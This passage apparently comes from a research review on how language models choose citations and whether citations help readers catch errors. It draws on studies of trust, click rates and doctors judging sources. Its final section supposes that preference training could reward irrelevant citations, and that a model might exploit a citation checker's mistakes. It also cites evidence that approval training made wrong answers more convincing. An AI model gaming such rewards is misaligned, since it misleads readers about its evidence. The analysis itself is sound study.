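In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) think that tests of inputs and outputs are not enough. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. Then they copied parts of the model's internal calculations from one run into the other and measured whether this made the model more likely to open a citation bracket.

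For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", the model's decision to cite a document depended heavily on whether "Uganda" appeared in both the question and the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest factors. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that a model can choose a citation through a simple matching process that runs in parallel with writing the answer. This would explain why a few planted words can change which source a model cites. They studied one model, mostly with questions about single facts. Choosing a citation by matching names also does not by itself mean that the answer came from memory.

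### Evidence on newer models

The replications appeared in 2026 but used models from 2024, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. Larger Qwen models made claims from memory more often, but this trend may not hold for models far larger than 14 billion parameters. Commercial products are also hard to test this way, and they seldom provide the probabilities that ContextCite needs.

*DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) reports low "citation faithfulness" for two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on scientific questions. GPT-5.5 scored 0.417, against 0.758 for a system the researchers built to correct its citations. They infer that the newer models answered mainly from memory. But the score measures whether the cited text supports the answer, so the models could also have scored low because they misread their sources. The researchers did not alter or remove documents to test whether the answers depended on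 them.

### When support is enough

One view is that a reader only needs the cited page to support the claim. A reader can check on the page that Marrowby Bridge opened in 1931, and the page is equally good evidence whether or not the model relied on it. Relying on a source can even make an answer worse, as when Qwen2.5-7B followed an altered passage and dated the first iPhone to 1967.

Wallat and colleagues treat a citation as the model's explanation of its answer. If the explanation is false, people may trust the answer for the wrong reason. The researchers are most concerned about law and medicine, where readers may not understand the cited document well enough to check the claim and must rely on the model having used it properly. In their view, a model that answers from memory should label the answer as such or leave out the citation.

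Finding sources after settling on an answer can also bias the choice of evidence. Suppose eight trials find that a treatment doesn't work and two find that it does. A model that learned in training that the treatment works, then looks for a page that agrees, will cite one of the two. The citation supports the claim, but the eight trials that found no benefit could not affect the answer. A model that does base its answer on the source it cites can still have this bias, because it can read all ten trials and use only one, much as WebGPT could cherry-pick its references.

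When pages agree, their formatting can also affect how often a model cites each one. Selvam and Ghosh took 113 pairs of pages that supported the same fact and had a model rewrite one page of each pair, once as continuous prose and once with headings and lists. GPT-5.4 cited the version with headings and lists about 0.5 more times per answer, but the effect on whether it cited the page at all was small enough to be chance. The study did not measure which pages the model relied on.

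For a date, an address or a quotation that one page can settle, it is enough that the cited page supports the claim, provided the reader opens the page. Whether the model relied on the page matters when the answer has to follow a particular document, such as a company's current refund policy. It also matters to anyone tracing the cause of an error or trying to credit the publishers whose work the model used. For a question such as whether a treatment works, support and reliance are not enough, because the answer also depends on the studies that the system found and left out.

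## What readers do with citations

In March 2025, people who saw an AI summary above their Google results opened one of its cited sources on 1% of visits to those results pages. The figure comes from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, which uses the browsing records of 900 US adults who had installed a tracking app. They made 68,879 different searches that month, and 18% of these produced a summary.

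Pew reran every search in April to find out what each results page had contained, and saved the first three links in each summary. It counted a click if the person next visited one of those links. This method misses clicks on sources after the third, and some summaries may have changed by April. But if a page appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, Pew counted the click as coming from the summary, which could make the figure too high.

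Google users clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of visits without one. The summaries may not explain the whole difference, because Google showed them more often for questions and long searches.

### Checking in experiments

Some of the people in Pew's records may have skipped the summary. People check sources more in experiments, where they have to read the answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had people ask a chatbot their own questions. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes two studies in which people answered factual questions with a chatbot's help. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a fact-checking study in which people decided whether to accept a model's verdicts.

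| Study | Situation | What counted as checking | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Ordinary Google searches | Opening a page cited in the summary | 1% of visits |
| Ding and colleagues | Rating answers to their own questions | Holding the mouse over a citation | 9.8% of answers with citations |
| *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* | Difficult questions, online | Clicking a source | 25.8% of answers with sources |
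| *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* | Factual and maths questions, thinking aloud on a video call | Checking a source | 63.8% of tasks with sources |
| *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* | Judging a model's verdicts | Opening both evidence passages for every claim | 64% of participants |

The rows measure different things, but people seem to check sources much more when their task is to judge the answer or when a researcher is watching. Habits also differ between people. In the online study of difficult questions, 189 of 308 participants never clicked a source, while 45 clicked one every time they could.

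### Why a low click rate doesn't make citations useless

A citation can help a reader who never opens it. If a chatbot says that Marrowby Bridge is closed and cites the local council, the council's name is a better reason to believe it than an unknown blog's would be. Some participants in the video-call study said they lost confidence in an answer because its sources were not reputable. But a publisher's name doesn't show what is on the page. In the broadcasters' tests, Gemini sometimes credited an organisation whose pages it had not cited.

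Many questions also matter too little to justify checking the citations. Someone who wants to know which actor played a minor part in a film loses almost nothing if the answer is wrong. One careful reader can also help many others, as Brereton did when he published the errors in Microsoft's Bing demonstration.

In the online study, participants checked wrong answers no more often than correct ones, which makes the low click rate more of a concern. When answers came with sources but no explanation, participants clicked on sources for 28.2% of the correct answers and 27.9% of the wrong ones. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the false answers probably seemed plausible. But readers need sources most for plausible errors, because they have no other warning.

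### Citations and trust

WebGPT's developers warned that references would make its answers look more authoritative. Ding and colleagues tested whether citations increase trust. Their 303 participants each asked ten questions and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences. Each participant saw answers with zero, one or five citations.

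For some participants, the citations were the top results of a Google search for the text of the answer, so even the relevant citations were found after the answer was written. For others, the researchers took citations at random from answers to earlier participants' questions. Both groups saw only a number in brackets and had to hold the mouse over it to see the web address.

Ding and colleagues found that average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, though the difference between one and five was small enough to be chance. After they adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points. The gain was 0.27 points smaller when the citations were random.

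The researchers conclude that citations increased trust even when they were random, but their figures support this only weakly. Trust was about 0.13 points higher with random citations than with none, a difference that could easily be chance. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

It is also unclear why random citations did worse than relevant ones. Participants hovered over a citation in only 193 of 1,976 answers, and in the rest they could not see where the citations led. Some of the gap may therefore be due to chance differences between the groups.

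People gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they checked. They may have checked because they already had doubts, or the web address may have given them doubts. Checking a random citation did not noticeably lower their trust in the next answers.

A larger experiment gives better evidence that references increase trust. For *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults answers that Google's AI had written to nine questions on topics such as gun control and vaccines. The wording was the same for everyone, but only some participants saw reference links. Those who did rated the answers as more trustworthy and were more willing to share them. They also spent longer on the answers, so the links did encourage some people to look more closely.

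References clearly increased trust in the answers about inflation, civilian oversight of the police and jobs replaced by AI, but not in the answers about the other six topics.

Li and Aral also report that invalid references increased trust as much as valid ones, but the two versions they compared were very similar. In seven of the nine answers, the researchers replaced one reference with a broken, invalid or invented one. They left the other two unchanged because Google's own references for them were already hallucinated. The experiment therefore shows that one more bad reference made no detectable difference to trust, but not that people would trust an answer just as much if all its references were false.

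### More citations, more votes

Search Arena, a public website run by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, lets people ask two unnamed chatbots with web search the same question and vote for the better answer. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed 12,652 votes from March to May 2025. Voters asked their own questions, so the votes are closer to everyday use than ratings of prepared answers.

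The researchers used the same kind of formula as WebGPT's reward model and added the differences between the two answers in features such as length and number of citations. Each feature's coefficient shows how much a lead in that feature adds to an answer's score.

The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209. If two answers were otherwise equal and one led by one unit on the researchers' normalised scale of citations, readers would choose it 55% of the time. The coefficient for length was larger, at 0.334, so with the same lead in length, readers would choose the longer answer 58% of the time.

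For about 800 conversations, a language model also judged whether each cited page supported its claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, both of which correspond to a preference of about 57%. Contradicting citations had no clear effect.

Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users do not distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations. Their result is consistent with this but has other possible explanations. Models that retrieved more material also cited more sources, so people may have preferred the extra research rather than the citations. The model that judged the citations will also have made mistakes, which could make the two groups look more alike than they are. The researchers stress that their analysis is correlational.

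Ding and colleagues found no benefit from five citations over one, while Search Arena's users tended to prefer the answer with more. The study designs may explain the difference. Search Arena shows users two answers side by side, so they can see which has more citations, but Ding and colleagues' participants saw only one format.

### Whether sources help readers catch errors

Higher trust is harmless if the answer is right, so a better test of sources is whether they help people accept correct answers and reject wrong ones. In the online study of difficult questions, 308 participants each answered eight questions, each with two possible answers, with help from an invented chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The researchers also varied whether an answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

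| What accompanied Theta's answer | Participant right when Theta was wrong | Participant right when Theta was right | Minutes spent when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 67.2% | 0.89 |
| Sources | 31.8% | 73.4% | 1.39 |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 78.2% | 1.05 |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 79.9% | 1.44 |

Sources alone helped participants avoid ten more errors per hundred wrong answers and did not make them reject more correct ones, but added about 30 seconds per question. This is good evidence that citations can help, because the researchers assigned the formats at random and published their plan in advance.

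However, chatbots usually give an explanation as well as sources. When participants saw both and Theta was wrong, they were right 23.1% of the time, hardly more often than when they saw only the answer. The explanations made wrong answers more convincing, which offset most of the benefit of the sources. One wrong answer claimed that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but the populations in its explanation, 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. Participants did better when explanations contradicted themselves in this way, but they were still right only 30.3% of the time.

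When Theta was wrong, even participants who clicked a source usually gave a wrong final answer. They were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not click. Participants also felt more confident when a wrong answer came with sources (5.43 out of 7, against 4.92 for the answer alone), and most of them still accepted it.

The conditions favoured the sources, which were all real and relevant and tended to be accurate, so a careful reader could often find the right answer in them. A page that repeats the chatbot's mistake would not help. But the questions were unusually hard, and Theta was wrong far more often than a good chatbot would be.

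### Quoted passages, full articles and explanations

A reader who follows a numbered link still has to find the relevant lines in the source. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), Irons, Cooper and colleagues tested how much it helps to show readers those lines. They randomly divided 162 people into three groups and asked them to judge 15 AI-written answers about three science articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw three paragraphs from it, and the third saw a language model's explanation of why the answer was correct.

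The researchers report acceptance rates and overall accuracy. Because 30% of the answers were wrong, these averages also give an estimate of how many wrong answers each group caught.

| What people could read | Seconds per correct judgement | Judgements that were correct | Wrong answers caught (estimate) | Correct answers accepted (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 74% | 91% |
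| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 81% | 84% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 40% | 98% |

The paragraphs saved about 13 seconds per judgement without a clear loss of accuracy. People who saw them were slightly too likely to reject correct answers, perhaps because the paragraphs sometimes left out the evidence. The explanations saved the most time, but people who relied on them missed more than half of the errors. Overall accuracy hides this, because accepting nearly every answer still gives a fairly high score when 70% of the answers are right.

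The full article seemed to work better than the three paragraphs when an answer was a list or a summary, which may draw on several parts of the text. The difference could be due to chance.

These results favour quoted evidence of the kind GopherCite displayed, with two qualifications. A search program chose the paragraphs by matching words in the answer, whereas a chatbot that picks its own quotations might choose ones that make its answer look right. The researchers also excluded participants who did not open the material they were given, so the study measured how well people judge evidence when they look at it, but not how often they look.

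The fact-checking study supports the same conclusion. People relied more on the evidence passages than on any other information, and some said they used the passages to see through persuasive but misleading explanations.

Highlighting doubtful text can also direct readers' attention, but the results are less encouraging. Li and Aral coloured statements according to whether Google had found similar or conflicting content online, and trust fell even when some of the highlighting was favourable. They did not test whether readers caught more errors. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on how people use such systems, describes a randomised experiment with 400 people in which highlighting uncertain words sometimes made people less likely to accept wrong answers, but generally did not make them better at telling which answers to accept.

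### Doctors who judged every citation

Expert readers who examine every source can still make mistakes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors in dermatology 16 questions each. The doctors first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, an assistant that cites clinical guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

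The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from the sources.

Support was a useful sign of whether CORA was right. On the questions that three doctors had rated, CORA was correct 92.9% of the time when most of them found at least one supporting source, and 65.8% of the time when they did not. But the doctors sometimes saw support for a wrong answer, and then the citation did harm:

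| Situation | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor changed to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The second row contains only 48 decisions, so its percentages are rough. The researchers also did not assign the support at random, so a doctor who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more inclined to judge that a source supported it. The difference is still large, and it occurred among specialists who had instructions to judge the sources separately from the answer, which doctors in a busy clinic would have less time to do.

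### What products might learn from users' preferences

If people prefer answers with more citations and don't check them, training chatbots on those preferences could increase the number of citations without improving them. Suppose a chatbot writes the same paragraph about Marrowby Bridge twice. One version cites only the council's page, which supports the paragraph, and the other also cites four pages about different bridges. If users choose the second version slightly more often, a reward model will learn to score it higher, and training will make the chatbot more likely to cite irrelevant pages. Finding a page that supports a claim is harder than finding one on roughly the same subject, so if both earned nearly the same reward, training would do little to encourage the harder task.

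This is an inference from how such training works. Miroyan and colleagues did not train a chatbot on their votes and measure how its citations changed. They propose using the votes to train reward models for automatic testing, possibly combined with objective measures such as whether the cited pages support the claims. The closest experimental evidence comes from Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human approval made a model's wrong answers more convincing, but their study did not involve web citations.

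WebGPT is evidence that training on preferences doesn't always have this effect. OpenAI used a reward model to select WebGPT's answers, and Chen and colleagues still found them well supported. But OpenAI told its raters to penalise unsupported claims, and someone casually voting on a chatbot's answer is unlikely to look for them.

The outcome therefore depends on who gives the feedback and what else the developer rewards. A developer could ask trained raters to open the sources, or reward answers that pass an automated check of whether the sources support them, though a model might learn to exploit the checker's mistakes. A simpler precaution is to hide the citations, as Miroyan and colleagues did to avoid biasing votes when they compared a model with and without search in ordinary chat. This removes the incentive to add citations for show, but it also prevents voters from rewarding a model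 for choosing good ones.
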